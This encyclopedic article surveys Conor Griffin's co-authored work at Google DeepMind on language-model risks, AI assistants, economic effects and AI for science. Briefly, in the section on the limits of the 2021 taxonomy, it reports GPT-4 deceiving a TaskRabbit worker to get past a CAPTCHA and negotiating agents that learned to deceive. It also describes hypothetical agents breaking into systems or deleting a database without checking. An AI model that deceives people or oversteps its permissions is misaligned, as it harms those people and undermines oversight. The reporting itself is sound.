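# Conor Griffin's policy writing on AI for science and advanced AI assistants

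## Who Conor Griffin is and what he has written

Conor Griffin researches AI policy at Google DeepMind. His main publication is *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), an essay in which he, Wallace and colleagues urged governments to speed up the use of AI in science. He is its first author. His other work covers harms that AI systems might cause and, more recently, the data scientists need for AI to be of much use to them. He wrote almost all of his published work with other employees of the company, which builds and sells AI, so it is hard to tell what he himself thinks.

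There is little public information about Griffin himself. He describes his job as "AI policy research at Google DeepMind" in Reletter's directory entry for *AI Policy Perspectives*, a newsletter he helps to write. He had joined the company, then called DeepMind, by December 2021, when *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, listed him with a DeepMind affiliation. The public record contains no more exact job title and no reliable account of his earlier career. An advertisement for an AI policy researcher at Google DeepMind says the role involves leading research and analysis on policy and governance topics to support internal decisions, so a job like Griffin's presumably includes work that is not published.

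### Language models and AI agents

A language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can predict and produce language. Weidinger and colleagues trace the method to the speech recognition research of Frederick Jelinek's group in the 1970s and 1980s. A speech recogniser has to find the words that a speaker most probably uttered, given the sound, and Jelinek's group split that problem in two:

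p(words | sound) ∝ p(words) × p(sound | words)

The last factor measures how well the sound fits the words. The factor p(words), the language model, measures how probable the words are in the language, regardless of the sound. "A pair of shoes" and "a pear of shoes" sound identical, so the first factor can't distinguish them. The language model gives "a pair of shoes" a higher probability because people write it far more often.

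Most current systems drop the explicit split but still assign probabilities to text. They use the transformer, a 2017 network design whose "self-attention" layers let the model take neighbouring words into account as it processes each word. Developers train the model to predict the next word. Once the models and their training text had grown very large, a single system could handle many tasks that engineers had previously built separate systems for.

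An AI agent is a system built on a language model that receives a goal and some tools, then plans and carries out steps to reach it. If someone wants the best train to Edinburgh, a chatbot replies with a paragraph of text, while an agent with access to a calendar and a booking site could buy the ticket. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay about agents in science, adds that an agent may break its goal into parts, run several subagents at once, correct its own errors, call online databases and write code that operates a robot.

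### The main works

Weidinger and colleagues began the 2021 report in autumn 2020 and finished it in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Few people outside the field had used a language model at the time. Griffin is fourth of 23 authors. They sorted 21 possible harms into six areas. They wrote the report to help organisations that work on language models make responsible decisions, to inform public debate, and to point research groups towards fixes. A reader's guide at the front offers a one-minute route and a ten-minute route through the document, with separate advice for people who build the models, for newcomers and for anyone interested in one particular harm.

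The 2021 report states that it leaves out the benefits of language models, and that a full ethical evaluation would have to weigh benefits against risks. It was designed as a catalogue of risks and takes no position on whether the technology is worth having, so comparing it with the 2024 science essay does not show that Griffin went from worrying about AI to being enthusiastic about it.

A shorter version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, appeared in 2022 at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, an academic meeting on computing ethics. Griffin co-wrote this version too.

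*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), published in April 2024, is a much larger work. It examines agents that people instruct in ordinary language and that plan and act on a user's behalf. The report has 57 authors, most of them at Google DeepMind or Google Research and a few at universities, and Griffin is listed nineteenth. Its twenty chapters cover topics from value alignment and privacy to economic and environmental effects. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues said they hoped developers would use it in their ethics and safety work, and that it would also help policy discussion, academic research and a wider public conversation. The three lead authors, Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and Geoff Keeling, signed the executive summary and the introduction. Groups of specialists wrote the chapters, which carry their own bylines, so Griffin's place in the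 overall list is little guide to which parts he wrote.

Griffin is the first of five authors on the November 2024 science essay, ahead of Don Wallace, Juan Mateos-Garcia, Hanna Schieve and Pushmeet Kohli. Griffin and colleagues addressed it to people "who make and influence science policy, and funding decisions". They wrote that no country yet had a comprehensive strategy for AI in science, and they hoped to inform one. They drew on more than two dozen interviews with people on the company's own science projects and with outside experts. Griffin also presented the essay in an online talk, BuzzRobot's *Seizing the AI Opportunity for Science by Google DeepMind*. According to the notice for the talk, he would explain why the team wrote the essay, where AI might help science most and how policymakers should respond. The notice listed 135 people as attending.

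For *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes* (April 2026), Griffin, Wallace and Brown interviewed 25 nuclear fusion experts about what data their field would need for AI and what stands in the way of getting it. The essay condenses a 20-page report and ends with practical proposals for governments, companies and philanthropies, mainly in the United Kingdom. Griffin and his co-authors offer it as a proof of concept that they hope others will copy in other sciences.

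*Conjecture Machines*, from July 2026, is harder to attribute because it has no byline. According to the text, "some of the authors" had recently made the fusion attempt, and only Griffin, Wallace and Brown signed the fusion essay. If "some" means at least two of the three, Griffin is an author unless the two were Wallace and Brown. The acknowledgements list sixteen people but none of these three, which is what one would expect if all three were authors, though it doesn't prove that they were. Griffin is therefore a likely author, but the essay is still best credited to Google DeepMind.

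Griffin is less closely connected with a later Google study. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) measured how scientists use AI, with data from 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini model and a survey of more than 600 researchers. Mateos-Garcia, who co-wrote the 2024 science essay, was one of the study's three leaders. Griffin appears only in a list of people thanked for "help, feedback and/or support", a phrase too broad to show what he contributed.

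### The newsletter

Griffin also writes for *AI Policy Perspectives*, a free Substack newsletter. According to the directory Reletter, it had published 88 issues over about three years by June 2026. Reletter lists seven writers: Griffin, Wallace, Theo Brown, Séb Krier, Julian Jacobs, Tom Rachman and Julia Haas. Haas is also credited on the 2021 report, Krier and Wallace on the assistants report, and Jacobs on the study of how scientists use AI. BuzzRobot called it "Conor's AI Policy Perspectives newsletter", but the list of seven writers suggests that he has a smaller role.

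The issues are looser and more topical than the reports. Those from mid-2026 included pieces on the football World Cup and AI, criminals as early adopters of technology, and morality in language models, as well as the fusion essay and the fifth instalment of a monthly series on four new papers about AI safety and responsibility. Of the five latest issues in the June 2026 listing, only the fusion essay opens with Griffin's byline, which he shares with two others. A post under his name alone would be much better evidence of his own opinions, but that listing shows none.

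The newsletter carries a disclaimer whose wording differs between directories. In Reletter's version, the contributions come from a range of thinkers, "all in a personal capacity". Sidestack's blurb for *AI Policy Perspectives* applies the phrase to the organisers, whom it identifies as members of Google DeepMind's policy team. Both versions are meant to convey that Google is not responsible for what the newsletter publishes.

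### Whose views these are

An author's name on a joint paper is evidence that they were willing to stand behind the whole paper, but weak evidence of what they think about any particular sentence in it. For the 2021 report, Weidinger and colleagues collected risks from the literature of several disciplines, from civil society organisations and from news reports, then added more from their own experience. Readers cannot trace a given risk to Griffin, or tell whether he argued for including it, argued against it or had no opinion.

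Author order is weak evidence of how much Griffin contributed to each work. In computer science, the first author has usually done the most work and the last has often supervised, while the places between are hard to interpret. This convention does not hold everywhere. Codreanu and colleagues, for example, state that they ordered their three leaders alphabetically. Griffin is first of three authors on one science essay and first of five on the other, but nineteenth of 57 on the assistants report. It is therefore reasonable to treat the main claims of the two science essays as claims that Griffin holds, together with his co-authors, but it would be a stretch to do the same with the assistants report.

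The 2024 essay appeared on a company's site, and its "we" sometimes means the five people who wrote it and sometimes Google DeepMind, as in "our AlphaFold 2 system", the company's program for predicting the structure of proteins, or "our CEO Demis Hassabis". Griffin and his colleagues admit that the essay reflects the vantage point of a private laboratory, but say they believe its case holds for the whole of science. They may be right, and the admission is to their credit, but it leaves open what they would have written with a different employer, particularly which examples they would have chosen. A policy of wider AI use in science would plainly suit a company that supplies the AI, which is a good reason to check the essay's examples against outside evidence, though not to reject its argument.

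The fusion essay appears both on the company's site and in the newsletter, where every contribution is supposed to be personal. The text is no more Griffin's own in the newsletter than on the company's site. The disclaimer changes who is responsible for the essay, but not the authors' jobs, colleagues or sources of information. The company's interests are visible in the essay itself. Among their reasons for concentrating on magnetic confinement, one of the two main routes to fusion power, Griffin and colleagues openly mention that Google DeepMind's own fusion team is pursuing it. They also give reasons unrelated to Google, such as the British government's choice of the same approach for its planned power plant. Even on the company's site, they take personal responsibility for errors, writing that "All mistakes belong to the authors".

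In late August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people would leave DeepMind in early September for Google's global affairs organisation. The move would bring the team closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work, and some people inside the company feared the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. It is unclear whether the change affected Griffin's own group. The two reports and the two science essays came out before the change.

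## The risks of language models and AI assistants

In 2021, Weidinger, Griffin and colleagues published a taxonomy of the possible harms from language models and their causes, grouped largely by how the harms arise. A model may repeat a slur because of the text it learned from, whereas a fraudster who uses a model to write emails is the cause of that harm, so different people are in a position to prevent each.

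| Risk area | How the harm arises | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model reproduces unjust or abusive patterns in its training text | Stereotypes; norms that exclude people; toxic language; worse performance for some languages and groups |
| Information hazards | The model reveals true information that is private or dangerous | Leaks of private data; correct guesses about private traits; disclosure of other sensitive information |
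| Misinformation harms | The model gives a high probability to false or poor statements | False beliefs; bad advice in fields such as medicine or law; encouragement to act unethically or illegally |
| Malicious uses | People set out to cause harm with the model | Cheaper disinformation; fraud and impersonation; code for cyberattacks or weapons; surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | People converse with the system and misjudge it | Overreliance; misuse of a user's trust to obtain private information; stereotypes implied by a system's apparent gender or ethnicity |
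| Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others | Environmental costs; inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative work; unequal access |

Weidinger and colleagues explained that language models can produce misinformation because they learn which sentences are probable, and a probable sentence may be false. This can happen even when the training text is true. A model that has read "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat". They added that a model that is right 99% of the time could be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people would come to depend on it. The more accurate model makes one-fiftieth as many errors, however, so it would do equal damage only if people acted on its answers fifty times as often, or in matters fifty times as serious. That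 is still possible, since few people would rely on a model that is wrong half the time for anything important.

The 2021 report also labels each risk "observed" or "anticipated". Observed risks were already well documented, while anticipated risks needed more analysis to establish how likely they were and in what circumstances. The labels describe the state of the evidence, not the severity of the harm. The report classes all three misinformation risks as observed and all four malicious uses as anticipated.

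The line between anticipated and observed risks is partly a matter of judgement. In 2021 the authors classed cheap disinformation as anticipated, although they described a student's blog post, written almost entirely by OpenAI's GPT-3, that reached first place on Hacker News. A year later, in *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) moved disinformation to the observed risks and cited the same student. Much of the evidence was the same, so the authors seem mainly to have changed their reading of it. They left code for cyberattacks among the anticipated risks. That label is out of date now that models can find and exploit software flaws, but the warning was good. In 2021 the authors had expected coding tools to need less and less human help, and had named malware as a likely use.

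The 2022 version, written for a conference, is also more practical. It gives evidence and possible remedies for every observed risk and covers the anticipated risks more briefly. It renames the "toxicity" area "hate speech" and the last area "environmental and socioeconomic harms". The total is still 21 risks, but leaks of private information and leaks of other sensitive information are now one entry, and manipulation by human-like chatbots is a new one.

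### From the source of a harm to a remedy

Weidinger and colleagues proposed that where a harm originates can suggest where to act against it. In their example, a leak of private data begins when developers gather training text from the web, including phone numbers and addresses that other people may have posted without permission. During training, the model memorises some of this text. Researchers who sampled the output of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, estimated that at least 0.1% of the samples were copied word for word from training text. Some contained personal details, which the researchers did not have to trick the model into revealing. The chatbot Lee Luda, made by the company ScatterLab, gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers, and its users brought a class action.

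Redaction means deleting personal details from the training data so that the model can't leak them. But a phone number on a shop's contact page looks the same as one that somebody posted out of spite, so any filter will delete some harmless text and miss some private text.

Differential privacy works during training. It is a mathematical guarantee that one person's data makes little difference to the finished model. In the standard definition, take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible finished models,

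P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

When ε is small, the two probabilities are almost equal, and nobody who studies the model can tell with much confidence whether the record was in the training data. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise during training, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. Web text is harder to protect because it isn't sorted by person. If forty pages contain the same address, a guarantee that covers one page at a time does little to protect the person who lives there. In 2021 the authors doubted that the method was practical for scraped web text, and in 2022 Weidinger and colleagues noted that researchers had applied it only when fine-tuning small models.

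A company can also limit access by keeping the model on its own servers, forbidding certain uses and watching for people who try to extract data. The private details remain inside the model, but fewer people can reach them.

The origin of the leak is clear, but a fix there is too unreliable to use alone. Knowing the origin still helps to rule out remedies that cannot work. For example, a model might correctly guess someone's religion from the way they write, even with no record of that person in its training text. The person would experience this much as they would a leak, but redaction would not prevent it. Remedies can also conflict. Tools that filter out toxic language wrongly flag the writing of marginalised groups more often than other people's, so developers who use them to reduce abuse may make their model serve those groups worse.

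### The limits of the 2021 list

The 2021 report deliberately left out the benefits of language models and most harms from making them, such as those linked to data labelers' working conditions and hardware supply chains. It also excluded models that combine language with images or robotics, risks specific to one application, superintelligence, and any risk that depended on capabilities "several years in the future". These limits kept the list of risks close to systems that researchers could already examine.

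The limit on future capabilities was bound to become outdated, and the period described as "several years in the future" has now arrived. The taxonomy therefore has gaps, for example in how it classifies hacking. If a criminal tells a model to write malware, the harm fits under "malicious uses". But if an agent breaks into a computer system because that is the quickest way to finish a harmless task, nobody has used it maliciously, and none of the six areas describes the cause.

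In the 2024 assistants report, Gabriel and colleagues describe a test that hinted at such behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, checked whether a preliminary version of OpenAI's GPT-4 could get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. The model identified the need for a puzzle-solving service but could not set one up. With some hints from the researchers, it apparently deceived a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle for it. The test shows deception as a step towards a goal, but it is weak evidence about what a model would do unprompted, because the researchers had steered it. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues had cited a 2017 experiment in which negotiating agents learned to deceive simply by pursuing their goals, and they listed this among the risks of conversation with a chatbot.

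A team of 13, including Griffin and five of his co-authors from the 2021 report, covered a wider range of risks in October 2023. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) merged existing taxonomies into one that covered images, audio and video as well as text. Like the 2021 taxonomy, it has six areas. One of them, "human autonomy and integrity", includes systems that circumvent "meaningful human control", so it covers the agent that breaks in to finish its task. Its example of a socioeconomic harm is unfair pay for people who label data, which the 2021 report had ruled out of scope.

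### What an advanced AI assistant is

In the 2024 report, Gabriel and colleagues define an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations. Griffin did not co-write the chapter that gives this definition.

A coding agent easily meets the definition, which requires an assistant to work in only one domain. A programmer describes a fault in plain English, and the agent reads the files, plans a repair, edits the code and runs the tests. The clause about expectations means the agent should check with the programmer before doing anything surprising, such as deleting a database. If it deletes the database without checking, it is still an assistant, but a malfunctioning one, because the definition depends on what its makers designed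 it to do, not how well it does it.

A thermostat would not count as an advanced AI assistant. It senses the temperature and acts on it, but it follows a fixed rule and does not plan. Adding voice control would give it a kind of language interface, but it still could not plan.

A chatbot that only answers questions is harder to classify. It has the language interface but carries out no sequence of actions for the user, so on a strict reading it also fails to meet the definition. Yet the authors count searching for information as a kind of action, so a chatbot that decides which sources to consult, reads them and then searches again comes close to meeting the definition, and may meet it. They also named Inflection's Pi, a product built mainly for conversation, among the earliest advanced assistants. The definition is clearest for systems that can change something outside the conversation,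 and these systems also raise most of the new risks.

### Whose interests an assistant should serve

Gabriel and colleagues define alignment in terms of the assistant, the user, the developer and society. They consider the common description of alignment, getting an AI system to do what its user wants, too narrow. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of these parties at another's expense. It might keep a lonely user talking because the developer profits from the time spent. It might obey the user in a way that harms others, or restrict the user too heavily for the sake of some collective goal. It can also fail in a way that harms somebody and benefits nobody.

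Suppose a user asks for a good table on Saturday, and the assistant books ten restaurants so that the user can choose later. The user is delighted, but nine restaurants hold empty tables and other diners go elsewhere. If every assistant did this, booking would stop working for everyone, including the users. The assistant would still get full marks on a test that measured only user satisfaction.

The four parties do not have equal claims. The authors assume that the assistant has no moral standing, so it doesn't matter morally if a user frustrates its goals. They also don't necessarily see an ethical fault in a product whose strong privacy protection deprives its developer of valuable data, since it might be well aligned even if it is not commercially viable.

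The scheme then depends almost entirely on how "disproportionately" is interpreted. Some limits on users are clearly fair and some are clearly oppressive, but a list of the parties doesn't show where fair limits become oppressive. Gabriel and colleagues answer that the principles should come from a fair process of social deliberation, though they acknowledge that developers currently make many of these choices in private. Their scheme is therefore more useful for identifying a neglected interest than for settling a dispute between two recognised ones.

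### The evaluation gap

Researchers have to observe an assistant in use to find out whether it serves these interests. Gabriel and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which most tests examine a model alone and so reveal little about its effects on users, other assistants or society. They recommend sociotechnical evaluation, which means testing a system together with its users and the society around it. Griffin had helped develop this approach in the 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues, which divided such testing into three layers and used misinformation as its example.

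At the capability layer, testers measure how often a system produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people believe those statements, which depends on who the users are and how the product presents its answers. One experiment found that people believed synthetic misinformation more readily as video than as text. At the systemic layer, researchers study what happens when millions of people use the system, such as whether trust in the news declines. That depends partly on whether a country has fact-checkers and other authoritative sources. A model that errs often may therefore do less harm than a more accurate one if its users are more likely to check its answers.

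The team also collected every relevant evaluation that its members and reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most tested only capabilities, and three-quarters covered text output. The team found four for audio and none for video. Coverage was thin even for the better-studied harms. Of 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, 60 dealt only with text, and many of the evaluations of discrimination considered only binary gender or skin colour. The survey included only methods already applied to generative AI, and it probably missed work by economists or sociologists who would not call their research a safety evaluation. The shortage of evaluations at the systemic layer may therefore be somewhat smaller than it looks, though hardly small enough to change the finding.

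In the assistants report, Gabriel and colleagues give AI developers the main responsibility for testing capabilities, product makers the main responsibility for studying users, and public bodies a special role in studying society. The weak point is that public bodies need data on who uses an assistant and for what in order to measure its effects, and the company holds most of that data. Timing is also a problem, because some systemic effects appear only after many people have adopted the product. Researchers still use the three-layer scheme. For example, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement between data labellers, summarises it in detail.

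### What assistants might do to the economy

The systemic layer includes the economy, where Griffin's contribution to the assistants report is easiest to identify because he is the first of six authors on the economic impact chapter. He and his co-authors consider employment, job quality, productivity growth and inequality. They begin with AI in general because they knew of almost no research on the wider economic effects of assistants.

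Early forecasters split jobs into tasks and judged which tasks a machine could do. In 2013 Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of jobs were at risk from computer-controlled equipment. Studies of that period usually found that routine, lower-paid work was most at risk. After language models improved, researchers found more exposure among educated workers such as translators and tax advisers. But exposure means only that AI could affect a worker's tasks, and the worker might gain or lose as a result.

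Griffin and his co-authors looked for actual effects in workplaces that had adopted AI. A 2023 study by Milanez covered almost 100 finance and manufacturing organisations in eight countries, and nearly 80% reported no change in the number of jobs. Other studies found a link with employment growth, or signs of weaker hiring that were too small to support firm conclusions. Griffin and his co-authors concluded that AI had not yet done major damage to overall demand for labour, but cautioned that the tools might not have been powerful enough, or in use for long enough, to show an effect. Milanez also found that where jobs did disappear, it was mostly because employers did not replace people who left. Such losses are easy to overlook because they fall on applicants who are not hired, and surveys of current staff do not include them.

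The evidence on individual productivity was more encouraging. In one experiment, software developers using GitHub's coding assistant Copilot built a small web server almost 60% faster than a control group. In a real workplace, more than 5,000 customer service agents received an AI assistant and resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. Newer or less skilled workers gained most in both studies, but in a study of telesales staff, the best performers gained more because they used the assistant more creatively. All these results date from 2023 or earlier, so they are poor evidence about AI agents that take over an entire piece of work.

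Productivity gains for individuals can also translate into smaller gains for the national economy. A sector's contribution to overall productivity growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its own growth. If software made up a tenth of an economy and became 30% more productive while productivity elsewhere stayed the same, overall productivity would rise by about 3%. Griffin and his co-authors also point to the Baumol effect. If software becomes cheaper, people may spend the savings on services such as health care and education, where productivity grows slowly. Software then accounts for a smaller share of spending, so its later gains contribute less to overall growth.

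The authors doubted that AI tutors would replace many teachers. Schools have generally needed teachers' help to make new technology work, the world was already short of teachers, and schools also teach children to live with other people. Private tutors seemed more vulnerable, though many work part-time and could build AI into their lessons.

Their forecast for programmers was bolder. GitHub suggested that Copilot was writing 30% of new code, and they argued that demand for programmers would stay robust even if that share rose to 80% or 90%, which coding agents have since made realistic. They expected the economy to want much more software, programmers to adapt quickly, people to remain central to checking that code was secure and lawful, and new programming languages to appear faster than training data for them.

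The argument about demand holds only if demand for software grows at least as fast as output per programmer. If each programmer produces twice as much, people must want at least twice as much software for employment to hold up. Demand had room to grow, since online sales made up almost 25% of retail in Britain but 3% in Africa. That does not guarantee it will keep pace, however, and the authors gave no estimate of how quickly it would rise. The other reasons depend more on the limits of the tools. An agent that can read a new language's manual, try out code and learn from the error messages needs fewer examples. Checking code is probably the task that people will keep longest, but a firm may need fewer people to check code than it once needed to write it.

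The evidence on job quality was mixed. Robots spared warehouse workers some heavy lifting but also put them under pressure to work faster. In a GitHub survey, between 60% and 75% of Copilot users reported feeling more fulfilled, less frustrated or better able to concentrate on satisfying work. However, GitHub sells Copilot, and the authors noted the lack of independent studies. Help for less experienced workers could narrow pay gaps, provided those workers have enough bargaining power to turn higher output into higher wages.

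The policy advice starts with measurement. Economists can count industrial robots by country and year, but had no comparable record of AI assistants. Griffin and his co-authors wanted governments to fund more studies, especially of job quality, and to combine data on occupations, start-up funding and cloud computing to get a more up-to-date picture. This is the best-supported part of the advice, because the chapter shows how little anyone knew.

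Next, they suggested that governments encourage useful kinds of assistant through research funding and careful adoption in public services. They were wary of going further, because officials who try to steer technology may protect obsolete jobs or stifle better ideas. Their last group of measures would help people cope with whatever happens, through training, consultation with employees before new systems arrive, a stronger safety net and support for jobseekers. They did not say how much of this a government should do or who should pay, which is what most of the political argument would be about.

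Public money for assistants would also benefit the authors' employer, although the uses they singled out (assistants for teachers, job seekers and scientific research) are easy to defend on other grounds. Seven months later, Griffin was first author of an essay on AI in science.

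## The case for using AI in science

In their November 2024 essay, Griffin and colleagues argue that scientific breakthroughs require more and more researchers, largely because scientists increasingly face problems of scale and complexity. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, works well on such problems. They conclude that governments should speed up the use of AI in science and steer it towards the areas where it would do the most good.

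As evidence of a slowdown, they note that the US scientific workforce has grown more than sevenfold in half a century, while productivity growth has weakened in much of the world. This is suggestive, but productivity also depends on investment, education and trade, so weak growth doesn't prove that discoveries have become harder to make.

Griffin and colleagues have more direct evidence about scale. Researchers must master an ever larger literature before they can add to it, which may be why they are making transformative discoveries later in life and why small teams write a shrinking share of papers. But Griffin and colleagues also blame the pressure to publish and a workforce that is too homogeneous. AI does not obviously help with either problem, and it could increase the pressure to publish by making papers quicker to write.

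The claim that deep learning is well suited to overcoming these obstacles has the best support, at least for some problems. Working out one protein's structure by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000. At that price, 200 million structures would cost $20 trillion. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold database offers that many for free, though these are predictions rather than measurements.

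The conclusion about governments also depends on whether scientists would adopt AI quickly without encouragement. In *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum cite a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 27% thought they had enough training, and only 22% of the American respondents expected AI to improve the quality of their work. These figures support training researchers and steering their use of AI more than speeding up adoption. But Griffin and colleagues point out that research built around AI is much rarer than the use of chatbots for coding and editing, so there may still be a case for speeding up its adoption.

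They name five opportunities, each tied to a bottleneck.

| Opportunity | Bottleneck | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The literature is too large and specialised to master | Google's Gemini model extracted data from the relevant part of a set of 200,000 papers within a day |
| Data | Scientists lack data on most of the natural and social world | A 2022 model predicted the functions of proteins, which led to new entries in three databases |
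| Experiments | Many experiments are slow or expensive, and some never happen | AlphaMissense classified 89% of 71 million possible one-letter DNA changes that alter a human protein as likely harmful or benign |
| Models | Equations struggle with systems that have many interacting parts | A 2023 system forecast the weather up to ten days ahead, faster and more accurately than traditional models |
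| Solutions | There are too many candidates to try | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad |

All five examples come from Google or Google DeepMind. They show that AI can help with each bottleneck, but not that it removes any of them. For instance, human experts had confirmed the effects of only about 0.1% of the variants that AlphaMissense covered, so it is mainly useful for helping laboratories choose which variants to test first.

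### AI-shaped problems and the case of AlphaFold

An AI-shaped problem has a huge number of possible solutions, plenty of data and a clear measure of success. In protein design, for example, a chain of 400 amino acids drawn from the 20 standard kinds has 20^400 possible sequences, or about 10^520. Griffin and colleagues add that the problem should be important enough to justify the effort and should allow intermediate results, because a team can't improve its method without some signal of progress.

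They call their list of what such projects need the "AI for Science production function". In economics, a production function is a formula, such as Y = F(K, L), for the output Y that a firm or country gets from capital K and labour L. Theirs has nine ingredients but no formula, and they call it a toy model. A funder couldn't use it to decide whether to spend the next million pounds on data or on computers, but it works well as a checklist.

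AlphaFold illustrates most of the ingredients on the list. The first is the choice of problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists had tried for fifty years to predict the shape from the sequence. Demis Hassabis, now head of Google DeepMind, first heard of the problem as a student from a friend who was obsessed with it. He returned to it years later, when the methods and data were ready.

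The second ingredient is evaluation. Since 1994, a competition called CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction) has asked research groups every two years to predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet released, so nobody can succeed by memorising the answers. Kohli, who leads science at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the 2024 essay, writes in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026) that the first AlphaFold led the field in 2018 but was still too inaccurate to be scientifically useful. His team rebuilt it, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 essentially solved the problem.

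The data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures. Journals require scientists to deposit a structure before publishing a paper about it, and professional curators keep the entries to a common standard. AlphaFold 2 also needed computing power, but comparatively little. The company's internal analysis suggests that a full training run used about as much energy as determining fewer than ten structures by experiment.

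Two more ingredients concern people. Griffin and colleagues credit a small, close-knit team that cared more about solving the problem than about authorship, and Kohli describes years of work with structural biologists. The next ingredients are adoption and partnership. The team gave each prediction confidence scores, so a biologist looking for a place where a drug might bind can see how reliable the prediction is likely to be for that part of the protein. The European Bioinformatics Institute helped build a training course and the free database, which more than three million scientists had used by 2026. The last ingredient is safety. Before releasing its later AlphaFold Server, the company consulted more than fifty experts, including biosecurity specialists.

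AlphaFold illustrates the list well but is a weak test of it, because the authors already knew that the project had succeeded. It also shows that the ingredients can take decades to assemble. CASP was 24 years old when AlphaFold first won, and the archive held decades of laboratory work. The predictions also have limits. Aiken and colleagues note that structural biologists have to assume every solved structure is probably wrong in some way, since proteins in a living cell are messier than any model of them.

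### Problems without data or a clear goal

The origin of life fits the definition badly. Life might have begun by countless chemical routes, so the search space is large enough. But little evidence survives from the early Earth, and nobody can check which route led to life. An AI system could propose many plausible routes without bringing scientists much closer to knowing which one was right.

Researchers can sometimes overcome a shortage of data. Google DeepMind's fusion researchers had little experimental data, but their partners in Lausanne had built a fast and accurate simulator that could supply simulated data. AlphaProof had few human-written proofs to learn from in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Kohli's team used Gemini to translate ordinary mathematical problems into Lean, and trained AlphaProof on every proof that passed the check. Both teams could make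 up for the missing data because they had a reliable way to test answers.

A missing measure of success is harder to make up for, and even a precise measure can mislead. If a weather model predicts a storm slightly west of where it strikes, a simple score penalises it twice, once for rain that did not fall and once for rain it missed. A vague forecast of rain across the region may score better, though it is less useful to anyone deciding whether to evacuate. The company's weather team therefore tested its model on more than 1,300 metrics and on practical tasks such as predicting a cyclone's path. The definition of an AI-shaped problem would be better if it put a trustworthy measure of success first, ahead of plentiful data.

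### Creativity

Griffin and colleagues discuss five risks of AI in science and expect AI to do more good than harm in all five areas. They are least confident about creativity and equity.

The worry about creativity is that models smooth over the odd results that a curious scientist would pursue, make similar suggestions to everyone, and draw researchers towards problems that suit AI. The authors reply that funders can keep supporting exploratory work and research without AI, and that scientists can adapt the tools to develop their own ideas. They also expect AI itself to be creative. They distinguish three kinds of creativity: interpolation, which finds new ideas within the training data; extrapolation, which goes beyond it; and the invention of an entirely new theory, which they thought AI could not yet do.

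The largest study of whether AI narrows science's focus gives that worry some support. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. They used a language model to identify the papers that relied on AI, then represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space where similar papers lie close together. Batches of AI papers were 4.63% less spread out than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another. However, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations, which gives individuals a strong reason to use it.

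The narrowing is modest, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. If they added to other research rather than replacing it, science as a whole may not have narrowed. Hao and colleagues also concede that they could not fully establish cause and effect. Their explanation is still a problem for the 2024 essay, because the main factor they found was that AI research gathers where data is abundant, and Griffin and colleagues recommend abundant data as a reason to choose a problem.

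Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) reached a more favourable result in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, which analysed over a million publications. They counted a paper as creative if it was both novel and well cited. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best at combining old ideas in new ways, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem introduced relatively more new concepts. Citations may partly reflect fashion, so the measure could overstate how creative AI papers are.

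The two studies are compatible. A hundred teams could each apply a new method to the same rich dataset and produce papers that look original compared with earlier work but resemble one another. On this evidence, AI probably does more to improve individual papers than to broaden the range of questions scientists ask. The essay's proposal to collect data in neglected fields therefore addresses the worry better than its hopes for machine creativity.

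### Reliability

Language models invent citations, AI researchers sometimes report only the tests on which their systems do well, and easily generated text could overwhelm journals with poor papers. Griffin and colleagues reply that science already suffers from fraud, statistical mistakes and unreported negative results. They say AI could help by standardising routine work, spotting doctored images and checking claims against the literature.

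Errors have been getting past the checks. R&D World described an analysis that found 2,564 papers with one or two fabricated references and 246 with three or more. Among them were 79 systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatments. Journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the flagged papers, and never because of the false references. Software could catch such errors fairly easily, so the figures also support the authors' view that AI could help if journals use it.

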